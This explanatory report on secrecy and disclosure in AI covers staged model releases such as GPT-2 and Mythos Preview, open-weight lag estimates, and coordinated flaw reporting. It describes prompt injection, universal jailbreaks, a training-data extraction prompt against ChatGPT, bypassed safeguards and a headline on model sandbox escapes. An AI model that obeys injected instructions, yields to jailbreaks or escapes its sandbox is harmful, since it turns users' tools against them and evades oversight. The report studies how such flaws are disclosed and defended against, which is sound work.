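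The same reasoning applies outside the military. The Cato Institute's *secrecy unsafe* quotes the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, who argues that officials who restrict information lose the help of experts better able to find weaknesses and solutions. How much they lose depends on what outsiders can contribute. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software, which many programmers can improve, with the location of land mines, which an army would learn little from publishing.

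Kantrowitz also argues that secrecy protects people who do their jobs badly. He quotes a 1982 order by President Reagan that forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency or to avoid embarrassment, and reads it as a list of ways they might abuse secrecy. *Security Classification of Information* cites secrecy about fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s and 1960s as an example of unnecessary secrecy. Citizens who can't see the evidence have to trust an official who tells them they would agree if they knew what he knows.

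The lock industry may be another example. Blaze says he was told that it had known about the master-key weakness for more than half a century without warning its customers. This is hearsay, though the Schlage instructor's account supports the claim that the industry knew. The instructor also told Schwartz that few institutions wanted to pay for robust security. His company recommended keys that were harder to copy, which added only 1 or 2 percent to the cost of each door, but builders often had instructions to choose something cheaper. Blaze later summarised the locksmiths' position as a belief that repairs would cost so much that silence was better for everyone. But customers who don't know about an attack can't judge whether protection against it is worth the price, and have no reason to ask for better locks.

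Kantrowitz accepts that some secrets are justified, such as the positions of submarines. He also thinks secrecy can work briefly in an emergency, before a new organisation has learned to abuse it, and cites the scientific projects of the Second World War. Breit's committee fits this description. Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy does more damage the longer it lasts is harder to support. He offers little evidence beyond the technological success of open societies, which had many other advantages, and outsiders can't easily measure how well a secret agency performs.

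The evidence from software is also weaker than many supporters of openness assume. Blaze, who says he does not regret publishing, points out that no study has found a significant link between public source code and better security.

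## Withholding AI research and AI models

An AI developer can describe an idea but keep the model secret, or sell access to a model but keep everything else about it secret. AI companies have done both since 2019, sometimes to prevent misuse and often to avoid helping competitors.

### What a developer can take back

| What the developer could withhold | What outsiders can do if they get it | Can the developer take it back? |
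|---|---|---|
| An idea, such as rewarding a model for correct answers so that it learns to reason | Work out the details, if they have the staff and computers | No |
| A training method, with the settings and data that made it work | Train a similar model with fewer failed experiments | No |
| Code | Train or run models without writing the programs themselves | No, once someone has copied it |
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards | No, once someone has downloaded them |
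| Access to a running model | Ask questions and use the answers, under the developer's rules | Yes, apart from the answers users already have |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* noted that a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. Anthropic was able to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 only because it had not released their weights.

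Keeping a model's weights secret isn't perfectly safe either. Thieves may copy them, as they copied the NSA's exploits, and a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model continued a piece of text one word at a time, and its largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, could write several paragraphs that held together. OpenAI published a paper about it but released only the smallest version. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) attributes this to fears of misuse, for example to write fake news. The larger versions followed in steps:

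| 2019 | Number of weights in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also let four research organisations study the full model before its release. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the models' text out of ten. They gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the next largest 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the largest version.

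Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist material and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but thought a detector in real use would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 percent. If OpenAI's detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and one text in a hundred came from a machine, about five of every six flagged texts would be written by people.

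By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had released a model of the largest size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, partly because he wanted to support a norm of caution. His model also turned out to be much weaker than the original.

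Two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own model with 1.5 billion weights. They had adapted another group's public code, collected web pages in the way OpenAI's paper described, and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. They argued that since two students could do this, withholding the model gave little protection, while releasing it would let more people study defences. The secrecy had lasted six months, and one group that disagreed with OpenAI was enough to end it.

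OpenAI still waited until November to release its own largest model, because it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. It concluded that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, for instance, had adopted similar release plans, but it was often unclear whom to contact at another organisation about unreleased work. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it could not see every threat.

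Critics such as Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, had complained from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and making it hard for academics to check its work. They were probably right about the danger of this model. If GPT-2 had been as useful to propagandists as OpenAI feared, some sign of it should have appeared after both versions of the full model were public. But OpenAI could not be sure in February that the danger was small, and waiting nine months to find out did fairly little harm.

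### Norms for publishing AI research

In November 2018, three months before GPT-2, MIRI announced a much stricter policy. It would keep its new research secret by default and publish a result only after deciding that doing so was safe and useful. MIRI worried that work meant to make AI systems easier to understand could also help people build more powerful ones. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without stopping to ask whether they could share them. Two years later, MIRI said that this research had largely failed. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm, and they couldn't point out mistakes while the work was going on.

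The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups, began working with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019 and issued six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to report more about their work, such as the computing power it used, and to discuss possible harms openly. It asked research managers to review those harms early in a project and to praise staff who spotted them. It also recommended that conferences and journals consider harms in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

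In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began requiring a statement on each paper's effects on society, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. Measures like these may make authors think about those effects, but they can't keep much secret. In 1940 an editor could stop a dangerous paper because physicists had few other ways to reach readers, but AI researchers often post a paper online before any reviewer sees it. Only their employer can reliably stop them, so companies now make most decisions about what to withhold.

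### Safety or competition?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not reveal the model's size, design, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was more important at the time, although he expected safety to matter more later.

Google DeepMind published more freely for longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding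 Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT-2 on it.

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. There is no obvious safety reason for that. The six-month wait also fits a commercial motive better, since a company can use the time to put a method into a product, but a dangerous method doesn't become safe in six months. DeepMind replied, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that deciding early what researchers may publish saves them wasted work. This may be true, but it gives little indication of whether DeepMind still publishes its most valuable papers.

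Competition therefore seems to explain most of the secrecy about training methods. Companies can easily present a commercial decision as a responsible one, because competition and safety often give them reasons to keep the same things secret. A better test of motive is whether a company gives up something it could sell. By that test, safety explains much more of the decision to withhold Mythos Preview in 2026 than of the secrecy about training methods.

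### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

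Good researchers had always found old flaws, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could also turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. In one case it linked several Linux flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the computer. According to Quartz, Anthropic says the model produces a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83 percent of cases. That figure may come from a benchmark, since The News International's *Project Glasswing explained* gives 83.1 percent as the model's score for reproducing vulnerabilities, against 66.6 percent for Anthropic's previous best model. If so, it doesn't measure how often the model can exploit a flaw it has just found.

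Instead of releasing the model, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It described the three flaws above, which had patches, and published hashes for many unpatched ones.

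At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets. But a bank that finds a flaw in software that other banks use has a good reason to warn them. In May, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks.

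Anthropic loosened its rules on sharing Mythos findings that month. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists who partners could now tell, including other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Partners still had to allow reasonable time for patches and leave out details that would help an attacker. Critics objected that the same few dozen organisations still saw everything first. Outsiders still couldn't use Mythos to search their own code, and received warnings only when a partner chose to send them.

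Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June it announced an expansion from about 50 organisations to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The additions included energy, water and healthcare organisations. In October it moved Glasswing members into a programme with three levels of access, for which any qualifying security team could apply. The original model was no longer Anthropic's best by 10 November, when *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the release of a new version.

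The public got a related model much sooner than Anthropic's warnings had suggested. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in late May the company said nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and researchers at Amazon soon found a way round them. Anthropic may have made rapid progress on safeguards in those weeks, but it was also under pressure from competitors who were already selling models with similar abilities.

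### What came of the findings

By May, few of the flaws that Anthropic found in a scan of over 1,000 open-source projects had been fixed. The scan produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent were serious. If the rest were similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws (The Decoder, *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*). Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (The Indian Express, *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*).

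In November, the security company VulnCheck published a much harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts 37,966 findings on Anthropic's ledger and only 217 marked as fixed. The ledger covers Anthropic's own scanning, not the work its partners did on their own products, and its record of fixes looks incomplete. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, mistakenly reported the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. Mozilla alone had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic's separate dashboard listed 629 patches for open-source projects.

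VulnCheck's other evidence is more troubling. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They had confirmed six as minor and were still assessing the rest. Duplicates on the ledger had risen from two in September to more than 1,600. VulnCheck plausibly attributes the increase to flaws being rediscovered during long delays, but a clean-up of old records may also have contributed to so large a jump in two months.

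VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 numbered flaws it credits to Anthropic, and doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. The low count is weak evidence either way, because attackers use only a small share of all published flaws, and an early patch would prevent attacks even on a dangerous one. It is also weak evidence of what criminals could have done with the model itself.

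Glasswing seems to have worked best for organisations that could fix the flaws they found. Mozilla, for example, has paid programmers and can send an update to its users within weeks. The extra months helped overworked volunteers much less.

### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*, OpenAI had tested a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected users. In September 2026 it had to decide what to do with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. It began releasing Astra widely but made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later.

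In April, Anthropic had withheld a whole model, so the public couldn't use it for other purposes either. OpenAI withheld only one function of Astra, so everyone could use the model for writing or mathematics. Anthropic had made much the same choice with Fable 5 in June. With this approach, however, anyone with an account can try to get round the refusals, and one successful method may work for every user. If that happens, a developer that keeps control of the model can at least repair the safeguard or cut off access.

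### How much time withholding buys

Withholding a model helps defenders if they can use the time before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. The usual way to estimate this time is to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by four months on average from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which no closed model was clearly better, based on a combined score from many tests of ability. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Epoch resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright,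 the lag grew to six months.

AISI measured hacking ability separately in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released during most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June, did about as well as Anthropic's best model from February. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from the previous November, though it was cheaper, at about $46 a run against $85.

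Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October, and a study covered by The Decoder found a lag of 5.7 months.

All these figures are rough, for several reasons:

- Open-weight developers may tune their models to public tests, so their models do worse on private ones. The true lag would then be longer.
- Companies don't always release their best models. An evaluator who can't include a withheld model will underestimate how far ahead its developer is.
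- Evaluators often use simple, standard software to run the models. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that this leaves out the tools that models learn to use in training. AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimated the open models.
- A past average can't predict how long others will need to match an unusually large advance. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would soon repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

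If the lag on cyber tasks held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. None is known to have matched it in every area, but at least one came close to the ability that had worried Anthropic. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fixes indicated where to look.

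Other closed models caught up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, sixteen days after the Mythos announcement. It became the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's Logan Graham had told people to prepare for such abilities to become widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. OpenAI could still block and ban users of GPT-5.5, so its quick release doesn't show that withholding Mythos Preview was pointless. But from then on, protecting the public depended as much on OpenAI's safeguards as on Anthropic's decision to withhold its model.

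The best estimate is that withholding a leading model gives defenders about half a year before attackers can run a similar model without safeguards, and perhaps only weeks before they can try to misuse a rival's product. Half a year is long enough for a well-staffed company to repair its main products, but too short for a hospital with equipment that nobody updates.

### Methods that speed up AI development

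Some findings in AI research make it cheaper or faster to build powerful models, rather than exposing a flaw. These are the closest match to the neutron measurements of 1939. A better training method can't be patched the way a software flaw can. Once it is public, a government or company worried about its rivals can do little except use it too.

Only two teams were trying to measure the neutrons from fission in early 1939, but more groups can do AI research today. Perhaps a dozen companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and many more people can test a new idea on a small one. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, which suggests that good ideas don't stay with the leading companies for long, whether because others rediscover them, imitate the results or hire people who know them.

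In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. The company described the approach only in general terms and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model of the same kind, with its weights and an account of how to train it. OpenAI's announcement had shown that the approach worked, and rivals needed about four months to produce a good version. After that, any laboratory could read how DeepSeek had done it, much as physicists everywhere could read Joliot's count of the neutrons released in fission in April 1939.

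A pact to withhold such methods would face the same problems as Szilard did, on a larger scale. The main American and Chinese companies would need to join, and each would lose money as well as credit by waiting. Members would also have to recognise which results were dangerous, which can be hard. In 2017, for example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training models on human judgements, partly to make AI safer. It later helped to turn language models into commercial chatbots, which sped up the whole industry.

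Competition already keeps many methods secret, even without a pact. But companies decide what to withhold based on its commercial value rather than its danger, so they may withhold a safety technique that rivals ought to have and publish a dangerous one that has no commercial value. The months gained through secrecy also benefit the public only if somebody uses them for something like testing the next model more thoroughly, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to use them to get further ahead.

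The case for withholding these methods is therefore weaker than for withholding a hacking tool from the public for a few months. It would be stronger for a method with little use except to make weapons, or for one that let a small group train a very dangerous model cheaply. Most other methods have large civilian benefits and are unlikely to stay secret.

### Secrecy and power

A company that keeps its best methods and models to itself may gain a lead that outsiders cannot measure. It can use a model internally to write software or do research while the public sees only an older one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned that this could give a few people great power without outside oversight. It proposed that companies set rules for internal use and share some information about it with governments. Glasswing raised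 a milder form of the same concern, since Anthropic alone chose which companies could use its best model to defend themselves.

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a company's claims about safety. In 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a short safety document three weeks later. British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a commitment made at an international summit. According to Fortune (2025), they complained that the document contained almost nothing about outside tests, and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part. The missing information would not have helped anyone build or misuse the model.

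A developer can let outsiders test a model without releasing it publicly. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while access was still restricted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks, so readers did not have to rely on Anthropic alone for evidence that the danger had grown. Such testing is possible only if the developer agrees or the law requires it, and the public still has to trust the tester.

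Several proposals try to keep dangerous details secret without giving companies complete freedom to decide what counts as dangerous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested that developers promote low-risk cyber tools to defenders, vet the users of more dangerous ones, and by default deny access to the most dangerous, with exceptions for a few trusted defenders. Glasswing looks much like the strictest of these arrangements. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, bringing together companies and governments, might eventually be better suited to such work.

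California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public, but they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A company can still call an embarrassing fact a trade secret, but investigators can later ask to see what it removed.

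## Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI companies have borrowed much of their procedure for handling flaw reports from coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software. The procedure works if there is a single developer to notify, the developer can reproduce the flaw, a patch removes it, and the patch reaches users. For AI models, the first three conditions often fail, and the last depends on whether the developer has released the weights.

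### How AI models differ from software

A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on its competitors too. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) calls such flaws transferable. Other companies also build the models behind these chatbots into their own products, often without the public knowing, so a finder may not know who is affected. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks finders to send a separate report to each affected company. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

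Reproducing a flaw is harder in AI systems because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI assistant reading it will follow them. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold keeps out flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in twenty, which would hijack about 50 of every 1,000 assistants that read it. Longpre and Appel suggest that people who find a flaw report how often it appears, which would let developers weigh rare but serious flaws.

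A programmer can add a missing password check and test that it works, but nobody knows how to find and delete the part of a model that lets a jailbreak work. Developers instead retrain the model or add a classifier, a separate AI system that blocks suspicious requests. Both make the jailbreak less likely to succeed but don't rule it out. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

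Fixing one jailbreak may leave many others. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that one of them helped to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The researchers only combined simple, public techniques. Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. A developer may block one class in days and still have no general solution, so both can be right.

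A developer that runs its own model can deliver a fix more easily than the maker of ordinary software, because every user gets the change at once and attackers can't compare old and new code to find the flaw. If the developer has released the weights, a fix in the next version doesn't protect copies that people have already downloaded. It is still worth warning companies that run the model for others, because they can add their own filters. Keeping a jailbreak for an open-weight model secret does little to prevent misuse of that model, because attackers can remove its safeguards directly. The better reason for secrecy is that the same jailbreak may work on models whose weights are private.

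### ChatGPT's training data, 2023

In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities handled a flaw in ChatGPT much as Project Zero would have handled one in Windows. Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include private information. The model behind ChatGPT seemed to output almost none of this memorised text, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to behave like a helpful assistant.

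In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a kind of prompt that made a chatbot stop responding in its usual style and produce ordinary internet text. It then revealed training data 150 times as often as when it behaved normally. The team checked for copying by comparing the output with nine terabytes of web text. They recovered more than 10,000 training passages for about $200 in fees, and estimated that more queries would yield over ten times as many.

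The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August, and waited 90 days, until 28 November, before publishing. This procedure suited the flaw fairly well because the attack worked on no other commercial model they had tested, so they had only one company to notify, and they could show how often it worked. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models in the study, from which they had extracted data by older methods.

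Other people found the same trick in early August, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise that the model was repeating its training data. The method was public before OpenAI received the report, so the 90 days of secrecy hid only the fact that it revealed training data. The secrecy could still have helped, since an attacker looking for private information had little reason to try an odd prompt that seemed to produce nonsense.

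OpenAI could patch the exploit by blocking prompts like this one, but that would not fix the underlying vulnerability, which was that the model had memorised the text. A different prompt might bring it out again. Nasr and colleagues warned developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards. A company planning to train a model on medical records, for example, could act on that warning whether or not OpenAI had fully fixed ChatGPT.

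### The proposals of March 2025

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed extending coordinated disclosure to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities. Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors made a more detailed proposal in March 2025. They wanted a standard flaw report, legal protection for testers, and a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected.

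The standard report would identify the AI system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. Longpre and Appel also wanted companies to pay for reports of safety problems, because most bounties that covered AI were limited to security.

Testers need legal protection because their work may require reverse engineering and automatic data collection, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Under the proposed "safe harbor", a company would promise not to take legal action against a tester unless it had evidence that the tester had broken its published rules for research. This should encourage cautious researchers to report what they find. But the promise would bind only that company, so it wouldn't protect a tester from prosecutors or from another company whose model they tested with the same prompt.

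The proposed Disclosure Coordination Center would do for AI roughly what CERT does for software. It would send reports to developers, data providers, companies that host models, app makers and government agencies, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and handle requests for more time. This would spare finders most of the paperwork, but a flaw that affects many companies would be as hard to keep secret in AI as in software. Each company would also learn of a weakness in its competitors' products.

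### What companies had adopted by late 2026

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Thirty-six percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Of the companies that took a position on prompt injection, 71 percent accepted reports of it, while the figure for jailbreaks was only 27 percent. This may be because prompt injection looks like an ordinary security flaw, in which an outsider harms a user, whereas in a jailbreak the user misuses the product.

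Anthropic and OpenAI both separate security reports from safety reports. OpenAI rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities through its security bounty between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026, it added a safety bounty for problems such as prompt injection. That bounty excludes jailbreaks, as does Anthropic's security bounty.

| Kind of flaw | Anthropic | OpenAI |
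|---|---|---|
| Security flaw in a website or app | Public bounty | Public bounty |
| Jailbreak that gives biological weapons help | Permanent programme, by application, with a confidentiality agreement | Occasional private campaigns, by application, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Jailbreak that gives hacking help | Open to anyone for Fable 5, unpaid, with no confidentiality agreement | Outside the public safety bounty |
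| Other jailbreaks | By email | Outside the public safety bounty |

Even the email route is confusing. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives one address for jailbreaks, and the Anthropic bounty rules of May 2026 give another.

Other large developers offer less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Companies may stay silent partly because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence.

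The confidentiality agreements are the most disputed part of the biological programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but participants need the company's consent to disclose it, even after it has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that this rule protects the company's reputation more than the public. The rule also leaves unclear whether a finder may warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

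There is a reasonable case for keeping jailbreak prompts secret for longer than software exploits, because a fixed jailbreak may still work with small changes or on another model, and no developer can patch a person's vulnerability to a biological weapon. But this doesn't justify hiding the jailbreak's existence from governments or other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that testers keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but be free to warn governments and affected companies. Testers could also describe the work publicly in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. That seems a better balance. Anthropic already allows much of this for hacking jailbreaks, where finders can report to other companies and publish once they have agreed the timing.

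Legal protection remains incomplete. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its disclosure policy in good faith, but the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic also welcomes emails about jailbreaks, so someone who sends one can't tell from the policy whether the promise covers them. An older version of OpenAI's bounty rules was clearer and extended safe harbor to research on model behaviour.

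### One report for many companies

The standard report has progressed further than the other 2025 proposals. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

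Their own tool, FLARE-AI, has six required questions and can produce one report for many recipients. By default it doesn't store reports centrally, so there is no single collection to steal. When it launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT, whose staff, according to Carnegie Mellon University, review them and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think disclosure is warranted. An existing public body can therefore do part of what the proposed centre was meant to do. But CERT can't make a developer respond, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

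Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic interview with Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the government's report. She thought the model had been "working as intended" for defenders, although the government had considered the jailbreak serious enough to justify export controls.

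Anthropic then drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Anthropic draft scores a hacking jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

The total gives a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it scores 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

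Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to judge how much one more leak matters. But those tools include other companies' models, so if several companies had equally weak safeguards, each could justify low scores for its own jailbreaks by citing the others' models. Developers also have an incentive to score their own models leniently. The draft lets them raise the calculated level but not lower it, which helps only if they calculated it fairly. It would be more convincing if an outside body graded the reports.

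### Reporting a dangerous ability before release

Sometimes a model works as its developer intended but is dangerous because of what it can do. Telling the developer is usually of little use, because the developer is usually the one that discovered the danger. It is more useful to tell people who could be attacked or who can organise a defence. In 2024, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, including Shaun Ee, proposed that developers and outside testers report dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would alert the agencies best able to prepare. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders.

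A useful report would describe what the model can do, how testers established this and how soon other models might match it. It can leave out the model's weights and training method, which a bank doesn't need to start repairing its software. But rivals can learn from the report that the ability is achievable, so the coordinator would have to limit who sees it.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the US federal government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His June 2026 order asks for something similar on a voluntary basis. According to Alston & Bird, it expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for a model. Ropes & Gray (2026) says it also provides for classified tests by the NSA. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised the government early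 access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, so the government will probably hear of any that are reported to Anthropic.

Some laws require part of this. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which can cover models the public has never seen. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model passes, or is certain to pass, a threshold based mainly on the computing power used to train it, though computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Act also has rules on reporting serious incidents, but those reports come after something has gone wrong.

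Who receives a warning first also matters. Under Trump's executive order, the government would get early access before a developer's other partners, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The NSA could therefore test a vulnerability-finding model for up to a month before the companies that have to patch the vulnerabilities can use it.
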